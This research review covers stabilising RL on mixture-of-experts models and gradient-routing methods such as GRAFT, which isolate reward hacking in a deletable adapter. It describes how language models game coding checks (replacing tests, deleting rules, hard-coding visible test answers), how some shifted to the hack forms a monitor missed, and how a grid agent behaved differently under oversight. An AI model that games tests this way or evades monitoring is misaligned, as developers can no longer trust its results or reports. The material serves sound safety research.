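Ma and colleagues tested R3 on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. With one update per batch, plain GRPO crashed at step 60, and its best average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 62.2. GRPO with truncated importance sampling, which applies a capped correction for the difference between the engines, crashed at step 105 with a best score of 66.2. With R3, training ran for all 180 steps and the best score was 71.8. With eight updates per batch, R3 scored 68.1, slightly higher than GSPO's 66.8, and the two together reached 69.0.

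*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* reports a conflicting result from experiments that used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With one update per batch, R3 did not improve an algorithm that already corrected for the difference between the engines. Without that correction, training collapsed even with R3. The paper suggests that the results conflict because Ma and colleagues trained for at most 180 steps and used an inference engine with higher numerical precision.

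With several updates per batch, training needed both replay and clipping to stay stable. An older form of replay, R2, reuses the routing choices that the training engine made before the first update. R2 worked better than R3 with two updates per batch, but R3 worked better with four or eight. This is probably because both methods train the model with routing that differs from the current router's choices, but R2 avoids this in the first mini-batch, an advantage that matters most when there are few mini-batches.

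*Router Drift Control* examines this side effect, in which an expert that the current router would select gets no update from a token if the old router didn't select it. The paper proposes leaving the routing alone and dropping the 8% of answers in which the use of experts has changed most. In asynchronous training, combining this filter with truncated importance sampling gave an average best score of 65.4 on two sets of AIME competition problems, compared with 60.9 for R3. R3's accuracy also declined late in training. The filter compares only how often an answer uses each expert, so it doesn't detect when two tokens exchange experts.

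In *PR2*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep replay but try to make it less outdated. They train a small predictor of how the router will change, then replay the predicted experts. This method scored 40.3% on the 2024 AIME problems, about 12 points more than ordinary replay.

The overhead of replay depends heavily on the software. Ma and colleagues measured 3.45% more time per token, plus up to 2.5 GB of ordinary memory per machine. *Relax* (2026) reports that R3 made each step 32% longer in veRL, the framework Ma and colleagues also used, but only 1.9% longer in a new system designed to move the routing data in the background.

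### Freezing the router

The simplest option is to freeze the router. This needs no extra memory, but the router can't adapt to the new task. Zhang and colleagues tested freezing and two forms of replay in a small model trained on number puzzles, with eight experts per layer and one active per token. None of the three consistently improved stability or final performance compared with their own method. Replay worked well in much larger models, so this small test isn't strong evidence against freezing either.

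Freezing the router prevents drift only in the router's own parameters, although Zhang and colleagues write that it removes router drift by construction. The hidden states that enter the router still change as the other layers train, so tokens can still move to different experts. Freezing also doesn't remove the rounding differences between the engines.

A gentler constraint may work better, although the best evidence comes from supervised training. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Moonlight-16B-A3B on mathematics while pulling its routing towards the original model's. The average mathematics score was 45.8, compared with 29.4 with an unconstrained router and 31.9 with a balancing loss. The method did not beat an unconstrained router on every model they tested.

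### Which experts run, and what they know

Reinforcement learning could change specialisation in two ways. The router could choose different experts for the same text, in which case the knowledge is still in the model and restoring the old routing could recover it. Training could also overwrite the knowledge stored in the experts, and restoring the old routing would not bring it back.

Researchers have mostly measured the first kind of change. In *A Stronger Teacher Within*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared how Qwen3-30B-A3B used its experts before and after training on mathematics. Before training, 0.44% of the model's 6,144 experts went unused on the mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this share several times over and concentrated the load more than any other method they tested. Their own method temporarily activates all 128 experts in each layer, trains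 that larger model and distils the result back into the original. It raised the unused share only to 0.72%.

*Harnessing Routing Foresight for Micro-step-level MoE load balancing in RL Post-training* (2026) reports that the overall load in the same model was uneven but changed little from step to step. The two findings are compatible, since small changes can add up over a long run. Neither shows that experts lost knowledge, because an expert that never runs on mathematics problems may still be useful for other subjects. Two experts could also exchange all their tokens without changing the load.

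*Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) addresses the second question more directly. After reinforcement learning on a mixture-of-experts model for audio, the routers in the upper layers had drifted about three times as much as the experts. The paper concludes that training changed the routing rather than the experts' knowledge. That is plausible, but the size of a change doesn't show its effect. A small change to an expert could still damage a rarely used skill.

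A better test would measure what the experts do. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) describes one that shuffles the rows of a layer's router matrix, so that tokens go to the wrong experts, and measures how much perplexity rises. A large rise means the experts aren't interchangeable. The experiments covered only pretrained models, but running the same test before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the experts had become more alike.

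Researchers could separate the two kinds of change by running the trained model on older material while forcing it to use the original model's expert selections. If performance recovered, the change in routing would have caused the loss; otherwise, the experts or other parts of the network must have changed. None of these studies reports such a test. Preserved routing patterns don't rule out damage. When Lee and colleagues rigidly enforced the original routing preferences during fine-tuning, the same groups of experts continued to work together, but performance fell sharply.

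## How well did gradient routing hold before it was tried on language-model reward hacking?

Gradient routing worked well in pretraining experiments, even with up to half of the unwanted data unlabeled, but the first version damaged the rest of the model. Nearly all of these experiments removed knowledge, such as biology, from models trained from scratch. The only reinforcement learning test used a five-by-five grid, and a much simpler method later did almost as well on it.

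### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues removed the topic of trees from a small language model with a three-step procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. The model had 28 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. Any story with a word such as "tree", "forest" or "woodland" counted as unwanted, and these stories made up 20% of the data.

The Expand step adds 64 new neurons to the feed-forward network in each of the first five layers. The Route step trains the whole model from scratch but changes how the original neurons in those layers learn from certain tokens in stories with trees. The new neurons learn normally. The Ablate step deletes the new neurons after training. A few updates on 64 stories without trees then repair some of the damage.

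The strength of the routing depends on the token. Each token has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which is lower the more typical the token is of tree stories, and the method multiplies the original neurons' gradient by

$$w - 0.75\,(1-w).$$

For "tree", $w$ is 0 and the factor is −0.75, so the original neurons' update is reversed and has three quarters of its normal strength. For "bird", $w$ is 0.585 and the factor is about 0.27. For "room", $w$ is 1 and the update is unchanged.

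Cloud and colleagues then hid the labels of some tree stories and treated those stories as ordinary data. They compared the method with data filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled tree stories. Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did whenever labels were missing, and the advantage remained after retraining on 64 tree stories. When every tree story was labelled, filtering resisted retraining best.

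Part of the higher loss came from general damage to the model. Its predictions on other stories also got worse, and routing more data made them worse still. The prompt for one story, about a kind girl named Lily, didn't mention trees, but the model still wrote "They looked man looked away from a big, searching for a toy." Adding and deleting neurons without routing did almost no harm, so the routing caused the damage.

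The damage was larger still in a model with 700 million parameters, where Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the target neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so the model lost more of what it was supposed to keep. The increase was larger on virology only after retraining, when the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. That comparison favoured the method, because the web text used for retraining was far more varied than the two virology samples. When Cloud and colleagues retrained on the original mix of data instead, the remaining gap on virology was about 0.1.

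### Absorption

The absorption hypothesis of Cloud and colleagues would explain why labelling some tree stories helps to remove what the model learns from the others. Under this hypothesis, the removable module learns features from the labelled examples, and these features are useful for a broader class of data. The module also runs on unlabelled examples of that class, so its features reduce the model's errors there. The rest of the network then has smaller errors to correct and learns less of the same thing.

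A toy calculation shows how much this could achieve. Suppose a retained module $R$ and a removable module $F$ must together output 1 on unwanted data. Both start at 0 and learn equally fast, and a share $q$ of the unwanted data has labels. Every unwanted example updates $F$, but only the unlabelled ones update $R$, so $R$ moves $1-q$ times as far as $F$. When their sum reaches 1,

$$R = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

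With 90% of the labels, $R$ ends at 0.09, and with half of them it ends at 0.33. If only one module ran on each example, $R$ would have to produce the whole output on the unlabelled data, and would end at 1 however few labels were missing. Filtering has the same problem, since the unlabelled examples are enough to teach the model the unwanted output.

The experiment with tree stories included such a one-module method, DEMix, a mixture-of-experts design from 2021. It gave each layer one expert for labelled tree stories and another for everything else. Unless every label was present, deleting the tree expert improved predictions on tree stories. The other expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled tree stories, so it was better at them. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the cause, because the two methods also differ in how much of the network they divide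 and how much data each part receives.

Cloud and colleagues found more direct evidence that a module can learn more than its labels cover. They routed the single token "California" to one dimension of a model's internal representation. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

The developers of gradient routing have since looked to mixture-of-experts models for improvements. One idea is a gate that reduces the removable module's output on ordinary data, so that deleting the module disrupts the model less. But if the gate also closes on unlabelled unwanted data, the method has the same weakness as DEMix.

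### Masking parameters instead of activations

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduced the damage to the rest of the model. The earlier masks blocked gradients at the output of a group of neurons. Gradients travel backwards through the network, so this also distorted what earlier layers learned. The masks still let unwanted data change the weights that carry the neurons' output onwards.

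The newer method, Selective Gradient Masking, computes all gradients normally and only then sets those of the retained parameters to zero. It treats data differently depending on the label:

| Label | Parameters that run | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | all | removable only |
| Wanted | retained only | retained only |
| Uncertain | all | all |

The second row trains the retained parameters to work alone, which Expand, Route, Ablate left to a brief repair at the end.

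#### Missing labels

In the first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the uncertain group. At every share above zero, the model without its removable part was worse at Spanish than a model trained with filtering or with the older masks.

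Leakage measures the knowledge that remains after deletion. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the second number divided by the first, about 0.7% in this case. For filtering, it is 100% by definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of labels missing, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

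These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting part of a network can push the probabilities of some words so close to zero that the loss overstates how much knowledge was removed. Shilov and colleagues correct for this elsewhere in the paper by adjusting the output probabilities after training, but they measured leakage without the correction.

Wrong labels can also mark wanted data as unwanted. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error. Their method removed more Spanish than filtering did, except when the classifier caught every Spanish story, but the resulting model was worse at English across most of the range of error rates. With 1% of the Spanish labels missing, its English was about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

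#### Where the updates go

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption inside the network by switching off all masking in a trained model and measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each group of parameters. They used the relative gradient norm, which is the size of the gradient divided by the size of the parameters. Spanish text produced a larger relative gradient norm in the removable parameters than in the retained ones, and English text did the reverse.

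This supports absorption, but less firmly than the paper suggests. The removable part is small, so a large relative change there can be a small change overall. For example, a gradient of size 0.02 is 2% of parameters of size 1, while a gradient of size 0.5 is only 1% of parameters of size 50, though it's 25 times as large. The retained parameters also received updates of similar size from both languages. The model had been trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows where updates would go once the separation exists. It doesn't show whether the separation forms when many labels are missing.

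#### Biology in Wikipedia

The second test trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted topic. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled whole articles, so plenty of biology probably remained in articles with other labels. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

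The table shows the compute penalty, which is how much less training an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. A high penalty is good on biology text and bad on the rest.

| | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |

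The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because they replaced the missing articles with more general text. The older masks have much larger penalties. A model that finished training with them was only about as good as a model with the weak filter was a fifth of the way through training.

The deleted knowledge was also slow to return. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model on biology. This took 350 steps with their method, 325 with the weak filter and 350 with the strict filter. It took 50 after RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted topic. General damage could make relearning slower, so they also compared their model with undertrained filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge. Their model relearned biology in about as many steps as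 the undertrained model with the weak filter. Its loss fell faster at first, however, so some of the knowledge was probably easy to recover.

However, the model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%, so it had never learned much of the biology. Looser masks and a larger removable part reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, and the penalty afterwards was still high, at 88%. The looser version may be the better one to copy for absorption, since a module that has learned little can't contribute much on unlabelled data.

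### Several modules on one core

Roland and colleagues' method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small feed-forward network, or module, for each topic to a core that runs on all text. In the main experiment, the model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The source of a text determined its label. The core data included general scientific papers in the same format as the specialist papers, so that a module couldn't appear useful just by learning what a paper looks like.

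The separation is deliberately incomplete. A virology batch always updates the virology module and has a 50% chance of also updating the core. General text always updates the core, and 20% of the time a randomly chosen module also runs and is updated.

Tests on children's stories show the effects of these two probabilities. Each score is a compute ratio, the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict the text as well as the tested model does, so lower is better for removed topics.

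| Topic batches that update the core | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Sharing updates improves performance on every topic, including those meant to be removed. The other probability, that a module runs on general text, matters most at its extremes. When modules never ran on general text, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module switched on. When a module always ran, the core came to depend on it and scored only 0.79 alone. Values in between gave about 0.93 with or without a module.

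DEMix also has a weakness unrelated to missing labels. It gives each topic a separate expert, so every expert has to learn basic language from its own share of the data. GRAM avoids this with its always-active core. In tests on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general text and 0.95 on kept topics, while DEMix scored 0.25 and 0.18.

#### Half of the labels

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 400 million parameters after hiding half of the labels. On unlabelled text, the core and all modules ran and learned together. With the modules deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed topics. Filtering scored 0.85, as did adapters trained on each topic after the rest of the model, because both methods treated the unlabelled text as general text. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 instead of 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but say they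 haven't tested that explanation directly.

Both this test and the Spanish one hid labels at random, which makes absorption easier because each unlabelled virology paper had a similar labelled one. A monitor for reward hacking may instead miss one kind of hack entirely. If that hack needs different features from the hacks the monitor catches, the toy calculation applies with $q = 0$, and half of the behaviour ends up in the retained module. The classifier in the Wikipedia test made natural errors, but nobody knows how much biology it missed.

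#### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

With complete labels, GRAM closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models lost more of a removed topic relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and retraining recovered less of it. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve mostly by learning general language, which helps with any topic, while large ones learn more about specific topics. Filtering showed the same trend, so it isn't unique to gradient routing. The trend also provides little evidence about absorption, because the test with half of the labels used only one model size.

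The largest GRAM model kept virology unexpectedly well, probably because of a change in the training code. Large batches don't fit in memory, so training code often adds up the gradients of several smaller batches before each update. In the smaller models, gradients from general text could get into a topic module's sum and dilute what the module learned. For the largest model, Roland and colleagues masked each small batch separately. In a check on a 200-million-parameter model, this raised the score on kept topics from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the score on removed topics, from 0.70 to 0.69. Masks that are correct for each batch can therefore fail if the code applies them after adding up the gradients.

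### Reinforcement learning on a grid

The 2024 grid experiment most closely resembles the problem of reward hacking. An episode ends when the agent reaches a diamond, the wanted outcome, or a ghost, the unwanted one. Only some of these squares are under oversight. If the agent ends on any other square, the training code detects that it reached a diamond or a ghost, but not which. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to behave differently there.

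Cloud and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy with a reward of −1 for a ghost under oversight and +1 for a ghost not under oversight or any diamond. The policy learned a small-scale form of reward hacking, in which it avoided ghosts under oversight but went to ghosts not under oversight whenever they were nearer than the diamond.

With gradient routing, the reward was +1 for both squares. The policy had two experts. When an outcome was observed, training updated only the matching expert and taught the gate to favour it. When the outcome was not observed, training updated everything. After training, the researchers fixed the gate on the diamond expert. With 5% oversight, this policy did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much, but it still walked over ghosts that lay on the shortest path to a diamond.

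In 2026, researchers who reran the experiment showed that the ordinary policy does well early in training, then gets worse as it learns to exploit the missing oversight. They held back some of the observed episodes, tested the policy on them during training and kept the version that scored best. This early stopping did slightly worse than gradient routing with 1% oversight, and the two were roughly equal over a range of oversight levels.

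Much of gradient routing's reported advantage on the grid therefore came from training the ordinary policy for too long. The rerun doesn't show that the experts failed to separate, and early stopping produces no module that engineers could delete. Early stopping also requires the held-back episodes to be representative of the rest. If a monitor can't detect a certain hack, a test based on that monitor won't show when the hack begins to spread. In a language model, stopping early could also prevent later progress on the actual task.

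The grid experiment has a more serious limitation as evidence about retain and forget adapters. These adapters have no learned gate, so the version of the experiment most like them is the one with a constant mix of the two experts, and in that version the specialisation faded.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Gradient routing for reward hacking also has to work on a model that already exists. The method's developers tried to remove knowledge by using Expand, Route, Ablate during fine-tuning, but couldn't get it to work. One of them suspected that it is too late to apply the method once a model's representations of concepts have formed. Roland and colleagues discuss the opposite order, in which fine-tuning comes after the modules are separated, and say that reinforcement learning from human feedback could either strengthen or erode that separation.

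Reward hacking may be easier to isolate than knowledge a model already has, because it mostly develops during reinforcement learning, when new adapters can learn it. But the model in Ward and colleagues' main experiment already hacked occasionally before reinforcement learning, so its frozen weights must have contained some of what hacking requires. Deleting an adapter does not change those weights.

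## Has gradient routing kept reward hacking apart in reinforcement learning?

In the few tests with language models so far, gradient routing has mostly kept reward hacking in a separate module. Ward and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a task that allows cheating. After they deleted the forget adapter, the model hacked in 1.6% of its answers, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Their method also worked in six toy environments. It is less clear why it worked, because in the 8-billion-parameter model, the hacks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common during training. The experiment therefore hardly tested whether the retain adapter would have learned them.

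### One training step

Ward and colleagues call their method GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning. The retain adapter $g_R$ and the forget adapter $g_F$ each add a small network to every layer of the frozen model. Where the original layer computed $\text{MLP}(x)$ with its feed-forward network, the new one computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x).$$

The last matrix of each adapter starts at zero, so the adapters have no effect at first. In Qwen3-8B, the model in the main experiment, each adapter has 28.3 million parameters, and the two together add about 0.7% to the model's size.

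Each round of training in that experiment begins with 1,024 answers to the target task, 16 for each prompt. The model writes them with both adapters on. It also writes 64 answers to other tasks, the anchor tasks, with the forget adapter off. The monitor flags some of the target answers, and the training code computes an advantage for every answer. It then updates the adapters with these weights:

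| Answer | Adapters that run | Weight for the retain adapter | Weight for the forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target task, not flagged | both | 1 | 1 |
| Target task, flagged | both | 0 | 2 |
| Anchor task | retain only | 1 | 0 |

The weight of 2 compensates for the masking. An unflagged answer shifts the policy through changes to both adapters. If a flagged answer changed only one adapter at normal strength, it would shift the policy about half as much. The monitor would then in effect become part of the reward, because hacks it misses would be reinforced more strongly than hacks it catches.

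The anchor updates train the model in its deployment configuration, with the retain adapter alone. Without them, no step would directly optimise that configuration. The anchor tasks in the main experiment are medium and hard LeetCode programming problems, in a form that doesn't allow hacks.

#### Leaving flagged answers out of the baseline

Masking causes a problem with GRPO's advantages. In the earlier group of one hack (reward 1) and three honest failures (reward 0), the standard advantages were +1.73 and −0.58. If the monitor flags the hack, the retain adapter learns only from the three failures, whose negative advantages push it away from honest attempts.

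GRAFT therefore subtracts the average reward of the unflagged answers only, and still divides by the standard deviation of the whole group:

$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\text{unflagged rewards})}{\text{std}(\text{all rewards})}.$$

The hack now has an advantage of about +2.31 and the failures have 0, so the retain adapter doesn't change. In general, the advantages that reach the retain adapter from a group add up to zero. If the monitor flags the whole group, the average covers all the answers.

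A drawback of this rule is that a lone unflagged answer is its own baseline, so its advantage is always zero. If 15 of 16 answers are flagged as hacks and the last one is an honest, correct solution, neither adapter learns from that solution, although it is the only example of the wanted behaviour in the group.

#### Stopping Adam from cancelling the weights

The optimiser also needs a correction, because Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Suppose a parameter in the forget adapter has a steady gradient of 0.01 when every answer has a weight of 1. If the monitor then flags every answer, the weight of 2 raises the gradient to 0.02, but Adam's estimate also rises to 0.02, so the step stays the same size. Similarly, if masking removes half of a steady gradient in the retain adapter, Adam scales the remaining half back up to full size.

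Ward and colleagues solve this with two gradients. With $g$ the gradient after routing and $\bar{g}$ the gradient that the adapter would have had with all weights set to 1, the two running averages are

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, \bar{g}^2,$$

and the step is proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. In the example, the forget adapter's step is now $0.02/0.01 = 2$ times the normal size, and the retain adapter's is $0.005/0.01 = 0.5$ times.

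### Qwen3-8B and the arithmetic game

The main experiment uses a task from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model gets a few numbers, such as 44, 19 and 35, and has to write an expression that uses each number exactly once and equals a target, such as 98. It returns two files, one with the problem and its expression and one with the test that checks the expression. The model can edit both files, and the reward depends on whether the returned expression passes the returned test.

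It can therefore cheat in three main ways: by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule about using each number once, or changing the problem into an easier one. Ward and colleagues defined a monitor that detects every replaced test but neither of the other two hacks.

Most models don't discover these hacks by themselves. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. They also tried first training models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. After reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked in 96.3% of its answers, almost always by disabling the check in the test file.

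Ward and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same preliminary training. Its hack rate before reinforcement learning was 4.7%, made up of 2.0% replaced tests, 1.6% deleted rules, 0.8% changed problems and a few other hacks. The monitor detects replaced tests, which were the most common hack and the one Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had converged on after the same training. This favours GRAFT, because the combined model can easily find a hack that is routed to the forget adapter.

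#### What the other methods did

With no intervention, the model learned to replace the test in most of its answers. Two of the three runs collapsed. On a version of the task with no files to edit, the average solve rate fell far below the starting model's.

When flagged answers received a reward penalty, the model stopped replacing tests. But it learned to delete the rule about the numbers instead, in about 26% of its answers, and changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference. The monitor didn't flag these deletions, so a developer relying on it would see a hack rate of zero. To show the danger, Ward and colleagues ranked the trained models by what a developer could measure, the reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks. Excluding GRAFT, the top-ranked model had been trained with the penalty and hacked in 28% of its answers.

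With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter cut the rate of all hacks to 1.6%, averaged over eight runs. The solve rate was about 16 percentage points above the starting model's, similar to the best of the other methods. But an appendix lists task performance as 79.2% and 60.2%, a difference of 19 points, so the exact gain is uncertain.

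The most informative comparison is with a version of GRAFT that did not use the monitor and updated both adapters on every target answer. It improved as much on the task as the full method, but after the deletion it still hacked in roughly 22% of its answers. So the full method's low hack rate came from the routing, since deleting half of the new parameters would not have been enough on its own. Training on the anchor tasks alone taught the model no hacks, but improved its performance on the arithmetic game only slightly.

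The comparison with the remaining methods is less certain. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) ran GRAFT eight times and each baseline three times. They tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, the penalty and one other baseline, but not for inoculation prompting, which used the rate from the runs without intervention. In their summary, they describe the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors.

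A penalty can also work well if the monitor misses nothing. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised every kind of tampering in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hack rate fell below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Removing the hacks from the preliminary examples worked better still. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other intervention they tried. Removing hacks from the examples is simpler than routing if a developer can check them reliably, and GRAFT is for cases where nobody can.

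### When only half of the prompts allow hacks

Inoculation prompting is GRAFT's closest competitor on this task. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) define it as changing the training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour. Developers leave the request out when they use the model. The idea is that training a model to hack on request makes it less likely to learn to hack in general. One prompt Ward and colleagues tried was "Your only objective is to make the test pass, by whatever means."

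When every prompt allowed hacks, inoculation prompting and preventative steering both reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and the model learned less of the task with either method than with GRAFT. Preventative steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations during training to make it hack more, then removes the vector after training.

Ward and colleagues then changed half of the prompts so that only the expression counted, and told the model in those prompts that edits to the test would have no effect. All the methods now reached roughly the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT's hack rate.

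This is probably because a model can hack whenever possible and still practice honest solutions on the other half of the prompts. If every prompt allows hacks, a model that always hacks produces no honest solutions for training to reinforce. GRAFT's advantage over inoculation prompting on this task therefore seems to depend on how completely hacking replaces honest solutions. Inoculation prompting is also easier to use because it needs no extra parameters and no monitor during training. Ward and colleagues used the monitor only before training, to find candidate prompts.

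### Six toy environments

To vary the conditions more widely, Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, on six simple tasks. Hacks were possible on half the prompts, which the model could learn to tell from the rest by some feature. In each task, the monitor missed one form of the hack.

| Task | Hack | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | repeat it several times | repetitions with other words in between |
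| Add two numbers | insert "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | answers without "indeed" |
| Sort a list | copy it unsorted | copies with commas or other text between the entries |
| Answer questions about objects | insert the same four words | answers in which "indeed" is the only one |
| Say which country a city is in | insert the same four words | answers without "indeed" |
| Answer a boss or a student | insert flattery such as "lovely" | answers without "beautiful" |

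In the task about objects, the answer "A banana is yellow" earns a reward of 1.0. Adding "actually" or "indeed" raises the reward to 1.1, but the monitor flags only "actually". Penalizing flagged answers makes "actually" a bad choice, but "indeed" still earns more than the plain answer, so the model learned to write "indeed" consistently.

Averaged over the six tasks, models trained with penalties or filtering kept hacking and almost always used the forms that the monitor missed. With GRAFT, the combined model used both detectable and undetectable forms, because its reward didn't depend on whether the monitor could detect a hack. Deleting the forget adapter then removed nearly all hacking of both kinds. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method and improved performance on the intended tasks, though often by less than a penalty did.

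However, the monitor still affected part of the reward in these experiments. Separate anchor tasks were hard to find for such a small model, so the anchor updates used the same prompts with a penalty for flagged hacks. These anchor updates used a fifth of the answers in each batch. A penalty alone produced undetectable hacks, so the anchor updates can't explain the low hack rates by themselves, but the method still combined routing with penalties.

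In a second version, the anchors were the prompts that didn't allow hacks, and there was no penalty. The model showed no hacking after the deletion, even with 16 times as many target answers as anchor answers. Reward penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six tasks, even when half of the answers came from the anchor prompts. But in the second version, the improvement on the intended tasks could have come from the anchor updates alone.

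In some runs, the hack rate in the deployment configuration fell only after the combined model's reward had levelled off. A developer who stopped training at that point would have deleted the forget adapter before the separation had developed. The 2024 grid experiment without a learned gate showed the reverse pattern, with separation appearing early and then fading.

### Transfer to other coding tasks

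Ward and colleagues also tested whether the forget adapter had learned specific edits to the arithmetic game or something more general. They took the Qwen3-8B models trained on that game and, without further training, gave them programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCode in a similar two-file format.

| | HumanEval: hack rate | HumanEval: problems solved | LeetCode: hack rate | LeetCode: hidden tests passed |
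|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| GRAFT, both adapters | 8.7% | 67.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |

On HumanEval, the combined model mostly used the hack it had learned, replacing the tests. On LeetCode, it usually wrote programs that returned the answers to the visible tests. This hack was impossible in the arithmetic game, where each prompt has one problem and no further tests. The combined model hard-coded answers in 30.8% of cases, compared with 8.8% for the starting model. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the combined model's rate to 7.6%, so the adapter contained at least part of a general tendency to game tests.

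Ordinary reinforcement learning spreads hacking in a similar way. The models trained without intervention hard-coded 31.2% of their LeetCode answers, and those trained with the penalty hard-coded 28.8%. Khalifa and colleagues saw the same kind of transfer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on the game, 38% of its HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks, up from 3% before. With GRAFT, the tendency still generalised, but most of it stayed in parameters that engineers could delete.

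The transfer has limits. The combined model's hack rate on LeetCode varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Ward and colleagues also tried five prompts that looked less like the arithmetic game. One showed the tests but didn't allow edits, and hard-coding remained common with it. With the other four, the combined model hacked about as often as the starting model. Deleting the forget adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points with these prompts, so the adapter had evidently also learned some useful things.

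### A 32-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning

Ward and colleagues trained the largest model in the study, Qwen3-32B, on a fixed set of examples instead of by reinforcement learning. The examples come from Terminal Wrench, a collection of attempts by frontier models at tasks such as fixing a system from the command line. Half of the training examples were hacks. A random fifth of the hacks had labels and updated only the forget adapter. About 44% of the remaining data was hacks. A random 1% of this remaining data served as anchor examples, including some hacks, and the rest updated both adapters.

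The test used 99 new tasks with known weaknesses in their grading. Each model tried each task once, with a prompt that asked it to get past the grading instead of solving the task. The GRAFT model didn't hack at all. The untrained model and a model trained on data without hacks each hacked in roughly 30% of the tasks, and GRAFT without routing hacked in roughly 80%. GRAFT also solved about as many tasks correctly as the model trained on data without hacks.

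Zero hacks in 99 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The result also means that the model ignored the prompt, which Ward and colleagues note developers may not want. If training had only kept hacks out of the retain adapter, the model would have hacked at close to the untrained model's rate of 30%, so the retain adapter must have learned to suppress hacking that the original model was capable of. Perhaps the doubled updates made the forget adapter push too strongly toward hacking, and the retain adapter learned to counteract it on honest examples, but the experiment didn't test this.

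Without the special prompt, the results were unclear. GRAFT's hack rate was among the lowest, but nearly all methods had rates below about 5% of tasks. GRAFT without routing was also below that level, and it solved more tasks than GRAFT. Hack rates were clearly higher only when models were trained on everything or on everything except the labelled hacks. Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method and chose the labelled hacks at random, the same easy case as in the pretraining tests with hidden labels.

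### Three possible mechanisms

Undetected hacks receive a high reward and update both adapters, so the retain adapter could still learn them. Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why it mostly didn't. Undetected hacks may be rarer during training (preempted exploration), each one may cause a smaller update (inoculation), or the forget adapter may take a larger share of that update (absorption).

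| | Preempted exploration | Inoculation | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic game | yes, undetected hacks didn't spread | possible | possible |
| Toy tasks where undetected hacks kept appearing | no | possible | possible |
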